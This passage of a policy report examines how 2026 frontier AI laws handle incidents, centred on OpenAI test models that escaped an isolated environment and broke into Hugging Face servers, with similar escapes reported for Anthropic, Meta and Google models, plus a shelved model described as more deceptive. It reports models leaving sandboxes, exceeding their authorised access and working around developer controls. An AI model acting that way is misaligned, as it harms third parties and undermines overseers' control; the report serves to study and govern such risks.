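This works less well when the promise is vague. TechNet, an industry group, objected that Illinois would make auditors reach "highly subjective" conclusions, according to WTOP News. That criticism is fair when auditors must judge whether safeguards are "adequate", but much less so when they check whether a company ran a named test. An audit also cannot make up for a weak framework. Zhu notes that an auditor who reads only the latest version will treat every weakened promise as the standard.

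Auditors also need access to more than a finished model. Sending the model questions and reading its answers would not show them how the company's staff use it internally or whether anyone ignored a warning. *Position* (2026), a paper on testing models by their behaviour, argues that such tests cannot verify the safety claims that governments now want checked.

The auditor's independence may be harder to secure. In Illinois the developer hires the auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts while earning consulting fees from the company. The pressure to satisfy a client could be worse in AI, because only a handful of developers are large enough to need these audits, and an auditor that loses one as a client may lose much of its business.

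In 2026, California passed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. But neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, as CalMatters points out.

### The first year in California

The public cannot yet see how many incident reports or internal-use summaries the state has received. People cannot obtain incident reports through public records requests, according to CalMatters (2025). Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give legislators and the governor an annual anonymised summary of incidents. Secrecy may make companies more candid, but it also prevents the public from knowing whether anyone acts on the reports. The office runs its reporting system through its cybersecurity centre, according to Cal OES's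 *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and it has hired at least one researcher who co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment's study of the law. This is some evidence of expertise, but it does not show that the office has enough staff to question what companies send.

There is more evidence about what developers publish. Zhu reports that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework in December 2025, with a promise about revisions that follows SB 53 almost word for word. Anthropic has since withdrawn the first three versions, so readers cannot check its list of changes against them. The framework is probably a response to the law, though new documents may not reflect any change in safety. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and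 Google DeepMind highest on safety overall, but its grades do not measure compliance with SB 53.

California has taken one major case to court, and it appears to rest mainly on laws much older than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and subpoenaed the company on 1 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. The suit seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also asks the court to make OpenAI monitor its models and test them in secure environments, a remedy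 SB 53 does not offer.

Bonta also alleges that the full extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident and is being singled out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. If Bonta is right, more than ten months of required disclosure did not give the state the information it needed.

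Supporters of SB 53 expected that more would be needed. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls required transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, whose lead writer is Scott Singer, calls the law a critical first step and recommends that California get fuller information about serious incidents and build its capacity to evaluate models. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) had already noted that the law gives officials no emergency powers. An official who read a report of imminent danger would need some other legal authority to act.

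By late 2026 California was returning to parts of SB 1047. OpenAI, which had opposed that bill, asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes. Their proposals, which his office announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include baseline safety standards, mandatory outside checks during training and after release, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. They would also let the state limit the use of AI to design its own successors. In February Wiener had said that audit requirements might return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

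The proposals would need new legislation and would require much more of state staff. Officials who set a minimum standard have to know which safeguards work, and officials who can shut a model down have to judge whether it is dangerous before it causes harm.

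## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: do the rules reach unreleased models?

Many duties in the EU's AI Act and the American state laws begin when a developer releases a model. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

The test measured how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, and OpenAI had reduced their usual safeguards to find the limit of their abilities. The models were supposed to stay in an environment cut off from the internet, but they got out and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained some private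 data. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's research network.

Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. On 30 July Anthropic said that three Claude models had breached outside organisations during tests, after a configuration error left supposedly isolated environments connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Meta reported a similar case within weeks. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

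### Who knew what, and when

Hugging Face, the FBI and the public all knew about the break-in before OpenAI realised that its own models were behind it. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's account.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees test agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity, and staff let the test continue |
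| 11–13 July | The models break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent broke in, without knowing whose model it was |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it traces the intrusion to its own models |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 2 August | The EU's AI Office gains its enforcement powers |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the alert of 27 June. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what the other team had seen in May. By the time OpenAI made the connection, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

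OpenAI told the Commission before it told the public, so its officials probably heard on 20 or 21 July, within about a day of OpenAI's discovery.

An earlier incident took four months to become public. On 12 May RubyGems, an online library of software for programmers, stopped accepting new users for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. On 11 September independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted the site. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, but said they had done so only for harmless tasks and to fetch public information. It said it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw.

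A Commission spokesperson then confirmed that OpenAI had filed no incident report about RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The duty to report was already in force in May, but the Act is unclear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported, so the lack of a report does not establish that OpenAI broke the law.

American authorities had even less right to the information, because no federal law clearly requires a developer to report such an event. They investigated afterwards, with Alabama's attorney general subpoenaing OpenAI in August and other states asking it to preserve documents. Bot Mutiny reports that in October the Federal Trade Commission demanded records about safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Australia fared worst, because OpenAI waited a month after finding that an agent had breached the country's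 Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox.

### Whether the AI Act covers a model that is not for sale

The AI Act is product law. Its duties for general-purpose models fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, and it excludes research, testing and development before that point. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny. He also thinks it is a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service if the agent escaped from a test. If he is right, the Act did not cover the prototype in July and would not have covered it later, since OpenAI had no plans to sell it.

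The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares, for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. An unnamed official later gave Euronews a narrower account, saying the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market, much as if a virus had escaped from a laboratory.

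The two statements are compatible if the duties exist from the start but the Commission enforces them only after an escape. That would be an odd way to run a law about prevention, because a developer with careless test procedures would hear from the regulator only after those procedures had failed. The lifecycle argument is also easier to make about a model that eventually goes on sale. A company that sells a model in March was plainly developing a product in January, but this prototype had not been sold.

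The Act's purpose favours the Commission. The European Commission lists escape from human control among the systemic risks of the most advanced models, and a model can escape before anyone has bought access to it. If the duties began only at release, a developer could also avoid them by not releasing its most dangerous model. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act. The Act's preamble offers some support for this warning, because it exempts a model used purely for internal processes only if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and people's rights are not affected. A prototype that helps a company develop its next product might not qualify for this exemption.

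The wording supports Scannell's reading, and a court may be reluctant to uphold a large fine that depends on a preamble and an inferred purpose. But the exclusion for testing does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that the test met that description once the models attacked a real company. OpenAI could reply that the phrase means trials that a developer intends to run outside the laboratory, and a court would have to decide which reading is correct.

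Even if the Commission won, it would still have to decide what to order. It can remove a model from the EU market, but that does little about a model that was never there, and OpenAI had already deactivated the prototype by 28 July. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can always say it has shut one model down and moved to another. He suggests that regulators spell out what they could require instead, such as keeping models off the internet until the developer has fixed the problem.

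### Why this incident may have been a lucky one

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion, but that future incidents may not be reportable. The facts were unusually favorable to the Commission. A second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, seems to have been on the market already. Hugging Face also operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. If an unreleased model had acted alone against a company with no European business, the danger would have been much the same, but the Commission's case would have been far weaker.

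Even if the Act covers the model, the incident still has to be "serious". DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which requires an event that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

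The intrusion does not clearly fit any of them. Nobody was hurt, and a site for sharing AI models is probably not critical infrastructure. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines do not bind courts. The RubyGems episode is even harder to classify if OpenAI's account is accurate. Euractiv infers from OpenAI's record that the company may be reading the duty narrowly, reporting only the worst incident known so far.

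Hennis (2026) writes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI also reported an episode in which its agents took over a German-language wiki as a message board, but Euractiv, which covered the Commission's statements at the time, says OpenAI did not report it. Euractiv is more likely to be right, since Hennis may have mistaken the Hugging Face report for one about the wiki.

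### American states cover the model but not the incident

California's SB 53 applies to a developer that has trained a frontier model, whether or not the model has been released, and its duties for large developers extend to internal use.

The difficulty is that the law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The loss of control did not count because no one was hurt at Hugging Face. OpenAI might still have had to report the models for deceiving it, since deception can count without an injury. The models had communicated through channels that OpenAI had not authorised and worked around its controls, but a lawyer could argue that working around OpenAI's controls is not the same as deceiving OpenAI. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape so far has clearly met it.

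The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, has a similar gap. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, citing the intrusion as a reason. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, developers would have to report only certain events, such as ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage, and only if they happened outside "structured testing". The intrusion began in a structured test, so the bill might not have required a report of the incident its sponsors cited. The bill's text was dated 13 July, before anyone outside Hugging Face knew of the break-in, which probably explains the mismatch.

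Lawmakers exempted tests because developers provoke bad behaviour on purpose to learn about it. A duty to report every instance would give officials more reports than they could handle and might discourage difficult tests. A better rule would exempt bad behaviour only when its effects stayed inside the test. A developer would not have to report a model that attacked a simulated hospital, but would have to report an incident if the model entered a real company's servers, whatever the test was meant to measure.

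### What incident reporting gives a regulator

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI. The EU's AI Act requires providers to report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay.

A regulator that receives incident reports from every developer can notice problems that no developer would notice alone. By mid-September, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all entered someone else's systems during tests. After the first such report, an official could have asked every other developer to check whether its test environments were isolated. A report also gives officials a starting point for questions, such as those the AI Office later put to OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026),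 in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Office's first requests to leading developers covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

All this depends on the developer noticing the incident, understanding it and deciding to report it. The EU's Code of Practice tries to encourage reporting by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this cannot help a developer notice or understand an incident. In May, part of OpenAI knew that agents were reaching the internet, but the company did not yet understand what that meant. When an outside laboratory runs the test, as one did for Google, the developer also depends on the laboratory to tell it what happened.

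The victims and OpenAI each had only part of the information. RubyGems knew on 12 May that something was wrong, and Hugging Face knew by 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. OpenAI knew in late May that its agents had got online, but not everything they had done there. An authority that received reports from both sides might have connected them, but this would require developers to report near misses as well as serious incidents. Hennis notes that companies are already expected under the Code of Practice to consider near misses when they review their risks, but the duty to report covers only serious incidents.

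The EU's other channels only partly fill this gap. The AI Office's confidential channel for employees would have suited a worried member of the team that saw the agents in May. But the general complaints form excludes the duties on general-purpose models, so a victim that neither works for the developer nor builds on its model has no dedicated channel for reporting a breach of those duties.

A regulator also cannot rely on investigations that developers commission alone. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face intrusion, and they published 91 pages. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That excluded the warnings in May and June, which matter most in judging whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests. OpenAI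 described those warnings in its own report, but it chose what outsiders would check. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

In September OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster and apologised to Australia for the delay. These are real changes in behaviour, but they followed weeks of bad publicity and several investigations, so the EU's reporting duty was only part of the cause.

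### Liability: judging the developer afterwards

Liability law does not require legislators to predict what models will do, because a court judges harm after it has happened. The threat of paying damages can make developers careful even about dangers that no statute covers.

In a negligence claim, the victim must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused the harm. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI, it could point to what staff saw in May and to the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. OpenAI has admitted that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response, but it would stress "hindsight", because negligence depends on what a careful developer should have understood at the time.

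A developer that makes the same mistakes in 2027 will struggle to argue that the result was unforeseeable, because OpenAI published a detailed account of what went wrong and called the intrusion a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The standard of care has risen without new legislation, which is a considerable advantage when the technology changes this quickly.

Negligence also requires no proof of intent. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the intrusion. A legal nonprofit has still sued the company under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the case completely without merit.

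The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further than negligence law, because it makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It would not help Hugging Face, because it covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and lets only individuals claim, not companies. An individual who lost personal files in a similar attack would face another obstacle, since a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that it never put the product on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that a manufacturer could argue that the product left its control against its will. He asks whether it should be enough for an AI company to say it did not want this to happen, or whether someone should examine what it did to prevent it.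 Courts already examine prevention in negligence cases, so for unreleased models negligence law may offer victims more than the newer directive does.

Liability, like incident reporting, depends on someone finding out whose model was responsible. Hugging Face could not have sued anyone on 16 July. The culprit in the RubyGems case was not publicly identified for four months, and might still be unidentified if outside researchers had not investigated. Unless the law penalises missing records, a developer that keeps poor records of what its agents do is harder to sue. Hugging Face would also have to prove its losses, and American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial harm.

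The largest harms are a different problem because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk each year of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $2 billion a year, but the developer can lose only $100 billion, so its expected loss is $100 million a year. It would therefore not spend $500 million a year on a safeguard that removed the risk, although the safeguard would save everyone else far more.

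Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap. If the developer had to buy $50 billion of cover and the insurer charged a fair price for the risk, the developer's expected cost would rise to $150 million, still well below the cost of the safeguard. The insurer would have its own reason to inspect test environments and charge careless developers more. But it would have few past losses to base its prices on, and one flaw in widely used software could produce claims against several developers at once.

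The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor operators to buy private insurance and help pay for one another's largest accidents, and it caps their total liability. A pool like this for frontier AI would be small because only a handful of developers would contribute, and the public would bear any damage that exceeded it.

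## The White House Accord: voluntary commitments in place of federal law

The United States has no federal statute written for frontier AI. After the break-ins of summer 2026, President Trump and six companies instead signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. ("Super Intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI of any kind.) The companies promised to control their models, check that the controls work and let an outsider check them too. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promises.

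### From fighting state laws to testing models

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some federal broadband money from the states that had them.

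National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that the Justice Department had its task force by January, but the Commerce Department's list had stalled by May. Political pressure worked better in at least one state, though Illinois still passed its audit law. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill, written by a Republican, that resembled California's law. It cleared a state House committee without dissent, but died in the state Senate after the White House told the Republican leader there that it was "categorically opposed".

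Meanwhile, Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find software flaws that people had long overlooked, gave the administration a reason to want some oversight of its own. In May, the administration considered requiring developers to get government clearance before releasing certain models. Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to Trump, compared the idea to the approval of new drugs.

The order Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker than earlier drafts. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, those drafts gave officials access to a model for 90 days before release, but after industry lobbying the final version cut this to "up to" 30 days. Trump's adviser David Sacks, who had opposed the draft, called the change "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their products.

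Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, agencies develop classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government early access, and together they choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model next. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence.

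This test measures ability directly, so it avoids the weaknesses of a compute threshold. But because the tests are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials have set the cutoff sensibly. The administration finished the detailed framework in August, but the official who confirmed this would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

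### The four layers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of its text, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates the White House announced on 3 December.

| Layer | What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangerous abilities, and stop them entering computer systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
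| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any faults | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the other three layers and receive their reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The Accord's first layer applies during training as well as after release, so its wording covers a model that escapes from a test before it goes on sale. The EU's AI Act may not cover that case. If the companies keep to the dates, they will also have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. However, the White House set a deadline only for hiring an auditor, not for finishing an audit.

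The Accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The auditor judges whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a company's monitoring looks only for attacks on banks, an auditor could truthfully report that it works even though it would miss an attack on Hugging Face. The minimum standards could prevent this if they are demanding, but the White House described them as "internal", which suggests that the companies will write them.

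The auditor's report goes to the company's own board. None of the four layers provides for sharing it with the government or the public, whereas Illinois will require companies to inform both.

### How companies kept their promises of 2023

The Biden administration had tried something similar. Fifteen companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, among other things, to let testers attack their models, share information about dangers and protect model weights from theft. Nobody cancelled these commitments when Trump revoked Biden's executive order.

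Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave the company a point for each question where its documents showed it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

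The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The study included five of the six companies that later signed the Accord, and their average was higher, at 71%. Besides OpenAI, these were Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Meta (67%) and Nvidia (50%). The sixth, xAI, had not made the commitments.

Companies did well on promises that suited their business. All sixteen published what their models could do, which also helps sell those models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

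Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because the other five companies scored at most two-thirds, so the average could not exceed 21%.

A low score does not show that a company broke its promise. The researchers counted only public evidence, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. Companies also have good reason to keep quiet about how they guard their model weights. But the scoring was also generous in one way, because a company got credit for a helpful step even if its other actions worked against the promise. And the study could not show what the companies would have done without the commitments. Its clearest finding is that the White House asked for promises without arranging for anyone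 to check them. The Accord's auditors would correct part of that mistake, but the public still could not see the audit results.

Promises made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check. Twenty companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, but eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had not done so by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Publishing a document is one of the easiest safety promises to keep, so a 40% failure rate is a bad sign for harder ones.

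The other twelve companies did publish safety frameworks, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) judged them against 65 criteria and gave them low scores. Many of the commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

### Two decisions in September 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, tests frontier models before release if their developers agree. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to the institute first. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, although the company had given American organisations access. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra the week before.

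Anthropic did not explain its decision publicly at the time. Later that month, it emerged that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until American officials had checked them. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Britain announced on 12 October that it had regained access. Asked whether the arrangement would last, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

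It is unclear whether Anthropic was following the White House's wishes on 1 September. Either way, Britain had no legal right to the model and could only negotiate. Voluntary testing for a foreign government therefore depends on both the developer and the developer's own government, and either can change its mind.

OpenAI, by contrast, dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

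This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a product launch to meet its own standards. The Accord cannot have been the reason, since the companies signed it a day after the news broke. But OpenAI was also under legal pressure, because several governments were by then investigating the Hugging Face intrusion. Its earlier record was worse. According to Basu, *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings months before the company's models began breaking into other organisations' systems.

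### Is the Accord better than nothing, or better than a law?

The companies signed the Accord ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. Congress is much slower. Eleven AI bills had cleared a House committee by mid-September, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The companies also know their systems better than legislators do, and can change a control in an afternoon if a model gets around it. They agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The Accord contains no compute threshold or list of approved tests that might go out of date. Marchant claims these advantages for soft law in general.

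The regular meetings carry a legal risk, however. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits against AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. A statute could require common standards without the companies agreeing on them among themselves.

The main objection is that promises do not change what a company gains by being careless. As in the earlier example of two racing firms, a firm whose rival keeps its promise still does better by hurrying. The only deterrent is embarrassment, which is unlikely to stop a company about to lose the race. A signatory can also leave at any time.

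Voluntary commitments apply only to the companies that make them. Microsoft and Amazon made the 2023 commitments but did not sign the Accord, and no Chinese developer signed either.

The signatories disagree about what the Accord achieved. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks celebrated it as the companies accepting responsibility. The text is compatible with both views, because it states that turning the four layers into law may make sense "over time". If the auditors are good and get full access, the Accord could improve safety well before any American statute requires audits. The record of the 2023 commitments suggests that some companies would fulfil the new commitments properly and others would do the minimum.

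### When a promise becomes enforceable

Misleading customers or investors is illegal, even though breaking a promise to the president is not. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) notes that officials already apply consumer-protection law to companies' claims about the safety of their AI.

Suppose a company tells customers in February 2027 that an independent auditor checks its controls, when it has not hired one. That is a false statement of fact about something customers may care about, and the FTC would have a fairly simple case. A statement about the future is harder to challenge. If a company sincerely promised in September to hire an auditor and changed its mind in December, it broke its promise but may not have deceived anyone, unless it kept advertising the promise. A court might also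 struggle to call a claim of "robust" controls false, because the word is so vague.

The FTC must also choose to bring the case. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the president's AI task force, so he might be reluctant to attack a presidential achievement, although his agency is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. State attorneys general do not need his permission to sue under their own states' consumer laws, as California has done against OpenAI.

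Securities law offers another means of enforcement. A publicly traded company must not mislead investors about anything important to the value of its shares. Google, Meta and Nvidia are already public, and Anthropic has prepared to go public. If one of these companies falsely reported that its board committee was reviewing safety audits, and the share price fell when the truth came out, investors could sue.

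That would compensate the shareholders but not the hospital whose computers a model had broken into. Companies can also protect themselves by warning investors in advance. According to Basu, Anthropic said in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". After such a warning, investors could hardly complain that they hadn't known AI was dangerous, though the warning would not excuse a specific lie about an audit.

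Lawyers are taking the possibility seriously. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to make sure these match what they tell Congress and regulators. The advice is sensible, but it shows that the more legal risk a clear promise carries, the more reason a company has to make a vague one or none at all. A statute does not have this problem because companies cannot choose whether it applies to them.

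### One national rule or many state rules

Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can pre-empt state law by passing a statute, but a president cannot do so by signing an executive order. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, made this point when Trump tried it in December 2025.

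The FTC has proposed a less direct method. The agency suggests that a developer may be deceiving users if a state law makes it alter a model's answers, for example to avoid discrimination, and users do not know this. Federal law would then override the state law. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) warns that no court has tested this theory. Even if courts accepted it, it would do little against laws like California's SB 53, which require developers to disclose information but not to change a model's answers.

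Supporters of pre-emption say that fifty sets of rules would burden companies, especially start-ups, and help China. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. It estimates that pre-emption would improve the federal government's finances by about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends mostly on an assumption about how much state laws slow adoption.

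The complaint is also weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. Only three states have frontier laws, the laws are similar, and their heaviest duties fall on very large companies. A developer that meets New York's deadline for reporting an incident also meets California's usual one. Complying would become a serious problem if states made contradictory demands, or if each required a separate audit by its own method.

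Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that states should go first. In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025), he calls them "laboratories of democracy" that can try out policies while Congress does nothing. Recent federal drafting supports this view. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a June 2026 House draft with the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's law and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk.

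The comparison with a laboratory has a limit, though. Unlike a new school curriculum, which affects the state's own pupils, a state law that changes how a company trains its models affects users everywhere, including those in states that voted for something else. This is a reason for Congress to write the rules eventually, but it doesn't justify blocking state laws before those rules exist.

### The bills in Congress

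Two bipartisan House bills introduced on 23 July 2026 would replace voluntary commitments with legal duties. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the June draft. The AI Kill Switch Act has an exemption for "structured testing" that might have excluded the Hugging Face intrusion.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations | Companies whose system cost over $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in a year |
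| Main duties | Publish risk plans, report incidents, submit to independent review | Keep the ability to slow or stop the system, report incidents within 15 days |
| Emergency powers | The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use | The Homeland Security Department could order a slowdown or shutdown |

The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act requires a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The Kill Switch Act has much larger penalties than any state law. A company that defied a shutdown order could owe $20 million a day (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

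The two bills' sponsors have differed over how far federal law should limit state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a different version, in which the federal rules would be a minimum and states could keep stricter laws. For example, if Congress required an audit every two years, Illinois could keep its yearly audit requirement under the new version but not under the original. Ted Lieu, the Democratic sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, also wants federal rules to be a minimum.

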